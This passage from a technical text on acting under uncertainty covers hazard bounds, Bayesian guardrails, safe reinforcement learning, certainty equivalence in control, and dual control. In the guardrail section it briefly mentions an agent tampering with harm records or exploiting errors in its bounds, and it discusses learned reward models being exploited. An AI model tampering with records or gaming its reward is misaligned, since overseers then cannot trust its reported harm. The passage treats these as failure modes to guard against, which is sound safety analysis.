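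The simple bound also assumes that the tester fixes the number of trials in advance. A tester who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good has many chances to be misled. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a kind of failure not seen before. With high probability, this bound holds after every trial simultaneously, so testing can stop as soon as it falls below an agreed threshold. In its simplest form, the method requires test inputs to be independent draws from one fixed distribution.

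How much a clean record shows about deliberate misuse depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four stages, where an AI agent has failed ten tests at each stage. At 97.5 per cent confidence, this record is consistent with a pass rate of almost 9 per cent at every stage. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports a 1 per cent limit on the chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that limit for only 10 attempts. Both results assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a stage in deployment than in testing, which the tests can't establish.

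### Limits on the average and limits with stated confidence

A developer might require the average hazard to be at most c, or might require the true hazard to be at most c with a stated confidence:

Limit on the average: average of h ≤ c

Limit with confidence: probability that h ≤ c is at least 1 − δ

Neither limit implies the other, as two examples show when c = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent. The first activity has a 10 per cent chance of having a hazard of 8 per cent, and otherwise has no hazard. Its average hazard is 0.8 per cent, so it meets the limit on the average, but it fails the confidence limit. The second has a 4 per cent chance of having a hazard of 90 per cent, and otherwise has no hazard. It meets the confidence limit, but its average hazard is 3.6 per cent, so it fails the limit on the average.

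For a single use, the average hazard is the better measure if the belief is sound, because it is the actual probability of harm. A confidence limit is more useful when many uses will share the same hazard, but it doesn't limit the hazard in the remaining 5 per cent of cases. A much stricter limit on the average covers both concerns because, by Markov's inequality, an average hazard of at most cδ, here 0.05 per cent, also guarantees the confidence limit.

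Limiting risk over a whole period requires even smaller limits at each step. *CENTRY* (2026) divides an allowed failure probability δ equally among three components of risk and T future steps, so each gets δ/(3T). The total cannot exceed δ, however the failures are correlated. If δ is 1 per cent and T is 100, each share is 0.0033 per cent, and the developer must also subtract an allowance for errors in the model's probabilities. By the rule of three, establishing a rate that low would take about 90,000 harmless trials. Equal shares are easy to set but can be wasteful, because some steps and components carry much more risk than others.

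Many safe reinforcement learning methods instead limit the average cost across episodes, where cost measures unsafe behaviour. A policy can meet this limit and still have some very bad episodes, even when the agent knows every hazard. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with a cost limit of 10 in which one agent's cost averaged 8.6 overall but 22.5 in its worst quarter of episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) therefore counts a policy as safe in the tail only if the average cost of its worst 10 per cent of episodes is within the limit.

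Confidence limits are also possible for language models. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains a model to keep its average score from a learned cost model below a threshold. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train against a stricter limit and then test the result on separate prompts. Their method returns the model only if

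mean cost + t × s/√m ≤ threshold

where s is the standard deviation of the cost over m test responses, and t is about 1.28 for 90 per cent confidence when m is large. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

In 30 trials, the method never returned a model that exceeded the limit. By the calculation used above for clean records, this puts its failure rate below 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, just inside the promised 10 per cent. Chittepu and colleagues also compared the method with Safe RLHF at five increasingly strict thresholds, but ran each only once per threshold. The new method met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

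This confidence covers chance variation in the prompts and responses but not errors in the cost model. Testing more responses shrinks the margin s/√m but doesn't remove those errors, because the same cost model scores every response. There is some evidence from a separate judge, GPT-4, which rated the new method's response less harmful in 46 of 100 comparisons and Safe RLHF's less harmful in 29, with the rest tied.

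### The Bayesian oracle bounds

Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability of harm under the true theory of the world without knowing which theory is true. They assume a countable list of theories that includes the true one, and each theory gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. A guardrail rejects any action whose bound exceeds a threshold.

Their simplest bound applies when observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's current probability by the harm it predicts, and selects the theory with the largest product. With enough data, the harm predicted by this cautious theory is at least as high as the true probability of harm. To see why, let P and h be the cautious theory's probability and predicted harm, and let P* and h* be those of the true theory. The cautious theory has the largest product, so

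P × h ≥ P* × h*

The true theory eventually becomes the most probable, so P* ≥ P, and it follows that h ≥ h*.

The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, and the bound can fail before then. Suppose the true theory has a probability of 0.3 and predicts a 50 per cent chance of harm, while a rival has a probability of 0.7 and predicts a 30 per cent chance. Multiplying each theory's probability by its predicted chance of harm gives 0.15 for the true theory and 0.21 for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival's figure of 30 per cent. That is lower even than the probability-weighted average of 36 per cent.

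An agent's choices affect what it observes, so its observations are rarely independent draws from a fixed distribution. Bengio and colleagues prove that even then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior. The guardrail can therefore rank the theories by posterior probability, keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it, and use the highest harm that any kept theory predicts. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this value is at every step at least as high as the harm the true theory predicts.

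This can require extreme caution. If the true theory has a prior of 1 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below 0.0005, so a theory with a probability of one in 2,000 can block an action. In practice nobody knows the true theory's prior, so the developer has to guess a suitable α.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Rewards depend on an unknown string of ten bits, plus noise, and any reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent received little reward and rarely exploded. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like one that used the posterior mean, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

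We should expect the mean to do well in this test, because the agent's prior matched the way the experiment generated the bits. That made the posterior mean the correct probability of harm for the next action. The test therefore gives little evidence about how the guardrails compare when the prior is poor. It does show that limiting harm only per action is dangerous. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10 per cent, and 25 actions at exactly 10 per cent hazard each would cause an explosion 93 per cent of the time.

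One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. Both fit the data equally well until the recording fails, so no amount of accurate data will favour the one the developer intended. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set, which lets the guardrail treat tampering with the records as harmful in itself.

Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for errors when a neural network estimates these bounds, particularly if the agent learns to exploit those errors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* sets its guardrail's threshold conservatively to allow for estimation error. A fixed margin like this works only while it is larger than the errors.

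### Experiments with uncertain hazard models

Robot experiments give a more direct comparison between using only the mean hazard and also using its uncertainty. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained robots with a safety model that checks each proposed action and switches to a recovery policy if the action looks dangerous. They compared an ordinary point-estimate model with a new one that outputs a mean risk and its uncertainty. One version of the new system intervened only when the mean risk was high, and another also intervened when the uncertainty was high. All three systems used the same recovery policy. The table gives the average number of unsafe events during training.

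| Reason for intervening | Removing a block from a stack | Placing a nut on a peg | Inserting a USB plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk from a point-estimate model | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| High mean risk from the new model | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| High mean risk or high uncertainty | 154 | 310 | 15 |

The new model's mean was no better than the ordinary point estimate, but adding its uncertainty reduced unsafe events by 34, 14 and 53 per cent on the three tasks. The robots also became better at their tasks, with success at inserting the plug rising from 66 to 83 per cent, so the system was not simply preventing them from acting. However, a stricter threshold on mean risk might have prevented some of the same events. The USB results come from a real robot and only three training runs per method, and Shithil and Liu offer no formal guarantee.

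Uncertainty is not itself evidence of danger. *BCPPO* (2026) penalises disagreement among several cost models, but notes that they may disagree because of limited data or unstable training, neither of which proves an action unsafe. Such disagreement is a good reason to hand over to a recovery policy or gather more information, but not to record the action as harmful.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its agent stays within its safety-cost budget in every training episode, provided that the agent's error bars contain the environment's true dynamics. The agent starts with a cautious policy that is already safe. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. The estimate rises with the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics. If the total reaches the budget, the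 cautious policy takes over.

In simulation, the method met the cost limit on all five tasks in which the real dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. On a task that involves swinging a pole upright, more pessimism made the agent meet the limit more consistently, with little loss of reward. On a real remote-controlled car, the method roughly doubled the starting policy's reward while staying within the limit. But the theorem limits only the expected cost of an episode, with high confidence, so an individual episode can still go badly wrong.

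## Separation of estimation and control

The averaging theorem for rewards requires the agent's belief to stay fixed. In one case from control engineering, an agent can keep learning and still treat its latest estimate as exact. The unknown in this case is usually the state of a physical system, such as a vehicle's position, and the agent already knows its objective.

### A linear system with noisy measurements

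The simplest version has one number to control. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, u the steering correction and y the reading from a sensor:

next x = a × x + b × u + w

y = x + v

cost per step = q × x² + r × u²

The disturbances w and v are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero. The agent knows a, b, q, r and the variances of the disturbances, but it never observes x directly. Its objective is to minimise the average cost. This is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, and the general version replaces the numbers with vectors and matrices.

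The best controller has two parts. The first is an estimator called a Kalman filter, which predicts the state and then moves the prediction towards the new measurement:

prediction = a × last estimate + b × last action

x̂ = prediction + L × (y − prediction)

The second part sets the action to u = −K × x̂. If a, b, q, r and both variances equal 1, L and K both settle at 0.618. The agent moves its prediction 62 per cent of the way towards each measurement, then corrects 62 per cent of the estimated deviation. If the sensor gets worse and the variance of v rises to 4, L falls to 0.39 but K stays at 0.618, so the agent gives each measurement less weight but still corrects 62 per cent of the estimated deviation.

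The disturbances to the state don't affect K either. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* varies their size in a similar system with a = 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.95, and K is about 0.52 at every noise level. The noise does raise the total discounted cost, by about 28 when its standard deviation is 1 and about 252 when it is 3.

### Why the variance drops out

Suppose one step remains, the action changes the state to x + u, and the cost is the square of the result. Write x as x̂ + e, where the error e averages zero given everything the agent has observed. Then

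E[(x + u)²] = (x̂ + u)² + 2(x̂ + u) × E[e] + E[e²] = (x̂ + u)² + Var(x)

The choice of u doesn't affect Var(x), so the agent should minimise the first term, as if x̂ were the true state. If the action adds a cost of r × u², the best action is u = −x̂/(1 + r), which is the same formula as when x is known, with x̂ in place of x. For example, if x̂ is 4, the variance is 9 and r is 1, the best action is −2 and the expected cost is 4 + 9 + 4 = 17. If x is known to be 4, the best action is still −2, but the cost is 8.

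For longer problems, we can work backwards from the last step. The lowest expected future cost is a quadratic function of the state plus a term that depends on the variances of later estimates. If no action changes those variances, the previous step has the same form as the last one, and the same argument applies. Actions don't change the variances in a linear-Gaussian system, because the agent knows its action u and the term b × u shifts the state and the prediction equally.

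This cancellation is not a complete proof in continuous time. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) describes a common mistake in the early literature of assuming, without checking, that the control cannot affect the variance. A non-linear controller makes the measurements non-Gaussian, and a proof has to show that the controller does not extract extra information from them. The usual discrete-time version avoids this difficulty because each action affects only later measurements.

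The argument above depends more on the quadratic cost than on Gaussian noise, which makes the mean easy to compute, because it uses only the mean and the variance. An online chapter titled *Certainty equivalence* gives an example in which an unknown W is −1 with probability 1 − ε and 1/ε − 1 otherwise, so its mean is zero. The agent must choose −1 or +1, and its cost is the distance between its choice and W. With ε at 1 per cent, the expected cost is 1 for choosing −1 and 2.96 for choosing +1. An agent that treats W as zero considers the two equally good, so it may choose +1, which has almost three times the expected cost. If the cost were the squared distance, the agent would be right to be indifferent, because both choices would have an expected cost of 100.

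### From a paint factory to a theorem

Herbert Simon proved a version of this result in 1956 while working on production planning, with a paint factory as the test case. Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, recounts that Simon and the economist Charles Holt chose a quadratic cost largely because it made the calculations manageable. With that cost, the factory could plan from a single sales forecast instead of a whole probability distribution. Setting up the decision rule took three hours with a desk calculator, and each monthly decision took five minutes.

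The researchers estimated that the rule would have cut the factory's costs by 8.5 per cent a year. But they compared it with the managers' actual decisions, not with a plan that used the full distribution of sales, so we can learn little from this figure about how well the quadratic cost fitted the factory.

Simon's theorem concerns the first action. The agent replaces every uncertain future quantity with its expected value, solves the resulting problem and takes the first action in the solution. It should then update its forecasts before acting again. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957) also limits the claim to the first period. Theil had published a similar result in 1954, but in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* he credits Simon with the first-period theorem and describes the later work as a generalisation.

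Estimation and control can still be separated in a similar way when the agent distrusts its model. According to *Certainty equivalence and model uncertainty*, an agent that wants a robust decision rule can keep the same optimisation step and change only its forecasts, making them with deliberately distorted probabilities.

### Separation is weaker than certainty equivalence

Separation means the controller needs only the estimator's output. If that output is the whole belief about the state, separation holds in any partially observed problem whose model the agent knows, because the belief contains everything in the history that matters for future decisions. Many control theorists use the term more narrowly. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) defines separation as requiring an optimal controller that uses the history only through the mean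 of the belief. Certainty equivalence also requires the controller to apply the same rule to this mean as it would to a known state.

Suppose an agent fills a tank, and each litre of overflow is three times as bad as a litre of shortfall. If its error in judging the level is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 litres, it should aim about 1.35 litres below the brim. In general, the agent needs to know the spread of its belief as well as the mean. If the standard deviation is always 2 litres, it can always aim 1.35 litres below the brim and needs only the mean, so separation holds even in the narrow sense. Certainty equivalence still fails, because an agent that knew the level exactly would fill the tank to the brim.

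"Replace the unknown with its mean" can also be ambiguous, because the result may depend on how we write the unknown. If c is equally likely to be 1 or 3, replacing c with its mean makes c² equal to 4, but the mean of c² is 5. Van de Water and Willems (1981) point out this problem in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*. They propose finding the best action for each possible case, then averaging those actions given what the agent has observed. This gives the same result however we write the unknown, and they prove that the discrete-time linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem is certainty equivalent in this sense.

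### The dual effect and a theorem that claimed too much

An action has a dual effect if it changes the agent's future uncertainty as well as the state. Driving closer to a road sign has one, because it moves the car and makes the sign easier to read. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, trace the idea to the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum. An agent's actions have no dual effect of second order if

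Var(x | measurements and past actions)

is the same whatever the past actions were. With several state variables, a covariance matrix takes the place of the variance.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, connected this property with certainty equivalence for systems with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, and measurements that can depend on the state in any way. Their theorem states that certainty equivalence holds for every such cost if and only if the actions have no dual effect of second order. Certainty equivalence does follow when there is no dual effect, but Derpich and Yüksel (2022) showed that the converse is false.

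The original proof splits the expected cost into a part that the certainty-equivalent action minimises and a penalty for future uncertainty. If that action is optimal, then either the penalty does not depend on the action, or the same action also minimises the penalty. Bar-Shalom and Tse ruled out the second case because the certainty-equivalent action changes with r, the weight on the action in the cost, while the penalty does not change with r. But when the estimated state is zero, the certainty-equivalent action is zero for every r, so their argument does not rule out the second case there.

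Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample uses this gap. The state starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and the first measurement gives no information. The agent acts, a disturbance with variance 1 arrives, and the next measurement gives only the state's sign. If a and b are 1, doing nothing leaves an expected variance of 0.73 after this measurement. Moving the state by 1 leaves 0.94, and moving it by 5 leaves 1.99, because the agent can then guess the sign in advance and learns almost nothing from it. The action therefore has a dual effect, but certainty equivalence still holds because doing nothing is both the certainty-equivalent action and the most informative one.

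The counterexample depends on symmetry. If the state had started with mean 1, the certainty-equivalent action would have moved the mean only part of the way to zero. The sign is most informative when the mean is exactly zero, so the best action would have been slightly stronger. The 1974 theorem is wrong as stated, but there is still good reason to doubt certainty equivalence when an action changes what the agent can learn.

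Derpich and Yüksel replace the old condition with a looser one. Certainty equivalence holds if the expected squared estimation error is the same under every policy in a set that includes an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. In one of their examples, a sensor is exact while the state stays within a range and noisy outside it. An extreme action could push the state out of range, so the old condition fails. The optimal controller never does this, so the new condition holds and the agent can safely use the estimate. They prove that their condition is sufficient but not that it is necessary, and checking it may require knowing something about the optimal policy in advance.

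### When the agent must learn the system

So far the agent has known a and b. Bar-Shalom and Tse note that controlling a linear system with unknown parameters is a non-linear problem. The next state contains b × u, whose variance is u² × Var(b) when b is unknown, so the agent's action now changes the next state's variance. Acting on the estimates is no longer optimal in general, but the loss may be small.

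Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, bound this loss. Their agent fits a model to data, treats it as exact and uses the resulting controller from then on. If the estimated parameters are all within ε of the true ones, and ε is small enough, then

cost of the agent's controller − cost of the best controller ≤ C × ε²

where C depends on the system. A bound of this form holds whether the agent sees the state directly or only through noisy measurements.

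The loss grows with the square of the model error because a small model error causes a proportionally small error in K, and the cost is flat around the best K. Suppose the agent sees the state directly, and a, b, q, r and the variance of w are all 1. The lowest possible average cost is then 1.618. Estimating a as 1.1 raises the cost by 1.3 per cent, and estimating it as 1.2 raises it by 5.2 per cent, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. Estimation error usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times as much data reduces the error tenfold and the loss a hundredfold.

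The requirement that ε be small matters. Suppose the true value of a is 1.5 and the agent estimates 0.8, with b, q and r still equal to 1. The agent then corrects only 46 per cent of each deviation, when it needs to correct more than 50 per cent. Deviations grow by about 4 per cent per step, and the cost grows without limit. No single margin of error is safe for every system. If an action's true effect is tiny and the agent estimates it as zero, the agent may conclude that it cannot control the system at all.

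An earlier controller by Sarah Dean and colleagues allows for model errors. Its guarantee covers considerably larger errors, but the guaranteed loss is proportional to ε instead of ε². Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness is important when uncertainty is moderate and that acting on the estimate is better when uncertainty is small, which agrees with Dean's experiments. Their bound is much less useful for deciding whether an agent's uncertainty is small or moderate. For partially observed systems, C includes the 26th power of a number at least 2, so it can be enormous even for a well-behaved system.

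An agent can also keep refitting its model as it acts, provided it adds random noise to its actions so that the data stay informative. Let σ² be the variance of this noise and T the number of steps. The noise adds about T × σ² to the total loss. The estimation error ε is about 1/(σ√T), and the loss per step from acting on the estimates is proportional to ε², so this adds about T × 1/(σ²T) = 1/σ². The sum is smallest when σ² is about 1/√T, which gives a total loss of about √T, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the loss per step were proportional to ε instead, the same calculation would give T^(2/3). Over a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. Mania and colleagues describe the √T rate as nearly optimal for this problem, so an agent can do well here by exploring at random, without planning what to learn.

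### Bounds for other partially observed systems

Most systems are not linear. In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that finds the policy that would be best if it could see the full state, then applies that policy to an estimate of the state. The estimate can be the mean, the most probable state or the last measurement. They compare this agent with the best policy that has access to the same measurements.

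The bound applies if the costs and dynamics change smoothly with the state. Let η be the expected distance between the true state and the estimate. For a single step, the loss is at most 2η times the greatest rate at which the cost changes with the state. Over more steps, the bound is a sum of similar terms, one per step. If the costs and dynamics change at limited rates, the bound is proportional to η, so halving the estimation error halves the bound instead of quartering it.

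Occasional large errors contribute to η in proportion to their frequency. Suppose a sensor is accurate to 1 centimetre 98 per cent of the time and can be wrong by up to a metre the other 2 per cent. Then η is at most 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98 centimetres, and the guarantee is about three times weaker than for a sensor that is always accurate to 1 centimetre.

The same approach covers unknown parameters in the dynamics and the cost function, which Bozkurt and colleagues treat as a hidden part of the state. But they define η as the largest expected error over all possible histories, including those in which the agent did nothing informative, so the guarantee is strong only if the agent would learn the parameters whatever it did. They also warn that certainty equivalence is unsuitable when observing the true state is optional and adds to the agent's cost. An agent that treats its estimate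 as exact will never choose to observe, just as the agent that planned with the posterior mean never asked which reward function was true.

### What carries over to learned rewards

Some of this theory applies directly to an uncertain goal. The person in the earlier example wants a room at either 18 or 24 degrees. If discomfort is the square of the distance from the preferred temperature, setting the room to 21 gives an expected discomfort of 9, compared with 18 for either extreme. Acting on the mean preference is then optimal, and it remains so at every step if the person's feedback is equally informative whatever the agent does. Under the earlier all-or-nothing reward, 21 degrees was worthless, so the agent needs good reason to believe that discomfort is roughly quadratic before it relies on the mean preference.

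There is no such reason for the quality of written answers. An agent that picks one response from a list also lacks the flat minimum that kept the loss small. Suppose two responses are truly worth 1 and 0.9. If the reward model undervalues the first and overvalues the second by 0.04 each, the agent still picks the better one and loses nothing. With errors of 0.06, it picks the worse one and loses 0.1. When the errors are just above 0.05, the loss is close to the earlier limit of twice the error. Smaller errors can also bring the loss close to that limit if the two responses are closer in value.

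A KL penalty restores some smoothness, because a small change in the reward changes the response probabilities only slightly. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and the agent maximises reward minus the KL divergence. Overvaluing one response by 0.2 lowers the true value of this objective by 0.005, and overvaluing it by 0.4 lowers the value by about 0.02, so the loss again grows with the square of the error. This calculation treats the KL divergence as part of the true objective, and it holds only for small errors.

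It is much safer to assume that errors are small in linear control. If the estimates of a and b are each within ε, the predicted next state is wrong by at most ε × (|x| + |u|). A working controller keeps x and u small, so it stays where its model is most accurate. An agent that maximises a learned reward is instead likely to move towards responses that the reward model overvalues, such as the repetitive answer about corporate transparency.

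Mania and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the cost. Modest errors in a quadratic cost do little harm, and one of their supporting results allows for them. In the example where a, b, q and r are all 1, an agent that overestimates q by 20 per cent incurs a cost only about 0.2 per cent higher than necessary. But an agent that estimates q as zero does nothing, and the state drifts further and further away. The robot that had never encountered lava could make this kind of mistake.

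In Bozkurt and colleagues' unknown-cost version, the agent observes the actual cost of each step, so it can discover that its estimate was wrong. A language model trained against a fixed reward model receives only the learned score. If the reward model mistakenly gives a response a high score, training makes that response more likely, and the error can't be detected from the score.

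## Actions that change what the agent learns

In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, an agent learns the same amount whatever it does. But most agents learn from the results of their own actions, so an action both earns a reward and produces data. In 1960, Feldbaum named the problem of planning for both "dual control". *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) equates dual control with what machine-learning researchers now call Bayesian reinforcement learning.

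A dual controller expects to learn and takes into account how its current action will affect what it learns. An agent can also update its belief after every measurement but choose each action as if no more measurements were coming. *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Tse, 1974) describes this kind of learning as accidental. In the earlier choice between A and B, asking which reward function was true was an action chosen purely for information, since it reduced the reward by 1 and otherwise changed only the agent's belief.

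### Planning over beliefs

The exact solution treats the belief as part of the state. Let s be the physical state, B the belief and γ the discount factor. The value V of the best plan satisfies

V(s, B) = max over actions of [expected reward under B + γ × expected value of V(s′, B′)]

where s′ is the next state and B′ is the belief after the agent has updated it. An action that leads to useful information therefore counts for more. An agent that plans as if its belief were fixed solves the same equation with B in place of B′, so information adds nothing to an action's value.

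The equation can rarely be solved exactly. An agent with ten options, each with its own unknown probability of success, could hold about 5 × 10^21 different beliefs after 100 attempts, depending on how many times each option succeeded and failed. A complete plan needs an action for each of those beliefs. When the unknowns are continuous, describing a single belief may take infinitely many numbers. Tse adds that V usually has no formula, so a planner would have to look up its values in a table too large to store.

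The linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem can be solved exactly, but a small change can prevent this. Klenske and Hennig consider a system with one exactly observed state variable, where the only unknown is how strongly an action affects the state. Even over two steps, the expected cost has no closed form.

### Caution

With one step to plan, the same problem is easy. An action u changes the state from x to x + bu, and the agent wants the result to be close to zero. Its belief about b has mean b̄ and variance σ². The expected cost is

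E[(x + bu)²] = x² + 2b̄xu + (b̄² + σ²)u²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the best action:

u = −b̄x / (b̄² + σ²)

An agent that treats b̄ as exact ignores σ² and chooses −x/b̄. For example, let x be 10 and let b be 0 or 2 with equal probability, so that b̄ and σ² are both 1. The certainty-equivalent action is −10, which the agent expects to bring the state to zero. The state instead ends at 10 or −10, so the cost is 100, the same as for doing nothing. The cautious action, −5, leaves the state at 10 or 0, for an expected cost of 50.

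To be cautious, the agent only needs to average the cost function over its belief, and it doesn't need to plan for learning. The certainty-equivalent agent averaged b instead of the cost, which is the same mistake as setting the room to 21 degrees under the all-or-nothing reward.

A cautious agent may learn very little, however, because small actions reveal little about b. If the belief about b is Gaussian and the next state includes a random disturbance with variance Q, the variance of b after the action is

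σ²Q / (u²σ² + Q)

With x = 1, b̄ = 0.1 and both variances equal to 1, the cautious action is about −0.1 and lowers the variance of b by only 1 per cent, whereas an action of −1 would halve it. Control theorists call this near-inaction the turn-off phenomenon. Klenske and Hennig write that such a controller will never learn or act, even when x is large, but this is strictly true only if b̄ is zero or the uncertainty is infinite. Otherwise the action grows in proportion to x and becomes informative when x is large enough.

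### Probing

A longer horizon gives the agent a reason to act more boldly than caution suggests. In 1976, Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated a two-step problem in which

next x = 0.7x + bu + 3.5 + disturbance

The state starts at zero, and each step costs ½(x² + 0.2u²), where u is the action and x is the state after it. In one setting, the belief about b has mean 0 and variance 0.5, and the disturbance has variance 0.2. The agent doesn't know whether a positive action will push the state up or down, so the certainty-equivalent rule and the cautious rule both set u to zero. This gives the agent no information about b, so both rules set u to zero in the second step too, and the expected total cost is 24.1.

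The best first action is 1.67, which lowers the expected total to 17.6. The action could easily push the state the wrong way, and it raises the expected cost of the first step from about 6.2 to 7.2. But it reduces the variance of b from 0.5 to about 0.06. The agent then knows which way to push, and the expected cost of the second step falls from about 17.9 to 10.4. An action of −1.67 would work equally well, because the agent only needs an effect large enough to measure.

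Bar-Shalom and Tse tested seven settings, and the table shows the first action and the expected total cost in three of them. The second action is always the best available, so the costs differ only because of the first.

| Setting | Certainty-equivalent | Cautious | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of b is −0.5 | 5.30 (cost 17.18) | 2.69 (cost 12.53) | 2.46 (cost 12.50) |
| Mean of b is 0 | 0 (cost 24.10) | 0 (cost 24.10) | 1.67 (cost 17.60) |
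| Mean of b is −0.5, weaker drift, no cost for the state after step one | 0.34 (cost 0.656) | 0.49 (cost 0.633) | 0.85 (cost 0.605) |

In the first setting, ignoring the uncertainty raises the cost 37 per cent above the minimum, and caution removes almost all of the excess. Bar-Shalom and Tse conclude that caution outweighs probing in every setting except the one where the mean of b is zero. The last row does not fit this conclusion well, since the best action there is two and a half times the certainty-equivalent one. Probing adds little to the cost in that setting because the state after the first step doesn't matter.

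They also built an approximate dual controller, which adds separate estimates of the cost of caution and the benefit of probing. It was practical even on a computer of the time, taking about 45 seconds for a 20-step problem with six unknown parameters. It was the only approximate method that probed when the mean of b was zero, and its cost of 18.7 was close to the optimum. In the other six settings, though, its average cost was somewhat higher than the simple cautious rule's. An agent with only two steps has little time to use what it learns, so these results probably understate the benefit of probing in longer problems.

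### An option the agent never tries

An unknown reward can create the same difficulty as an unknown b. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed is worth 21 per step. Eating from a nearby bush is worth 150 per step with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and the caterpillar finds out which by trying to eat there. Moving between the plants carries a penalty of 5, and the discount factor is 0.95.

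Staying on the weed forever is worth 21/(1 − 0.95) = 420. If the caterpillar tries the bush and finds food, it can stay there, which is worth 150/(1 − 0.95) = 3,000 from that point. If it finds nothing, it goes back to the weed, which is worth −5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420, or about 374. Trying the bush is therefore worth

−5 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374) ≈ 600

A caterpillar that plans with the mean reward values the bush at 15 per step. It calculates that moving there permanently is worth 280 and stays on the weed. Its belief about the bush is correct, and it would update that belief properly given new evidence, but it never gets any because it never goes to the bush.

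With these rewards, trying the bush is worthwhile if the chance of food is above about 2.8 per cent, but an agent that plans with the mean goes there only if the chance is above about 15 per cent. The best plan also depends on how much the agent values the future. With a discount factor below about 0.815, the agent does best to stay on the weed and never find out about the bush, so failing to learn is not always a mistake.

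Lidayan and colleagues argue that many common reinforcement-learning algorithms also choose actions as if the agent's beliefs were fixed. Developers compensate by adding random actions or a bonus for exploring. A bonus for unexpected observations can backfire, because a television that changes channels at random stays unpredictable but provides no useful information. In a small simulation by Lidayan and colleagues, a large enough bonus reliably produced an agent that watched the television and ignored the real reward.

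One proposal is to keep a running score, φ, of what the agent has learned and pay a bonus of γ × (new φ) − (old φ). If the score can never fall and has an upper limit, the agent provably can't settle on a behaviour that earns the bonus at the expense of the real reward. In the simulation, a bonus that combined such a score with a similar one for reaching unfamiliar states helped the agent find the real reward sooner.

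### Learning that stops at the wrong answer

The caterpillar collects no data about the bush, but an agent can also settle on a wrong estimate while collecting data at every step, even in a simple linear problem. Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated an agent that repeatedly refitted two unknown parameters and acted on the estimates, and found that its actions converged to the right value. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, disproved the conjecture that this happens in general, using a counterexample in which the actions can move to the edge of the permitted range and stay there.

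The edge is not essential to the failure. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, study an agent with no limits on its actions. It chooses an action x, observes

y = θx + noise

and refits θ by least squares after every step. The best action is θ − 1, so the agent uses its latest estimate minus 1. In their example, the true θ is 2.5, the noise has standard deviation 3 and the first action is 1. In 20 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs, the estimate converged to 1 instead of 2.5. Those runs were still stuck after 30,000 steps.

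An estimate of 1 makes the action zero, and then y consists entirely of noise. The least-squares estimate gives that measurement no weight, so it does not change. When the estimate is near 1, the action is small and each measurement changes the estimate only slightly. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate converges to the truth if the sum of x² over all steps grows without limit, and to 1 if the sum stays finite. They also prove that the second outcome always has a positive probability in this model, though how large depends on the details.

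For example, if a doctor already knows how patients respond to the standard dose of a drug, prescribing that dose reveals nothing about how the response changes with the dose. A few unlucky results with other doses can lead the doctor back to the standard one, and later records will contain nothing that could correct the mistake.

Knowing a little more in advance can prevent this. If the agent in the example knew that θ was at least 1.5, it would never choose an action below 0.5, so the sum of x² would keep growing and the estimate would converge to the true value. Changes in θ do not necessarily prevent the problem. When Keskin and Zeevi let the true θ rise and fall between 2.5 and 4.5, about 20 per cent of runs still got stuck at 1. They prove that an agent can avoid this without deliberate experiments if it bases its estimates on a suitably chosen window of recent data.

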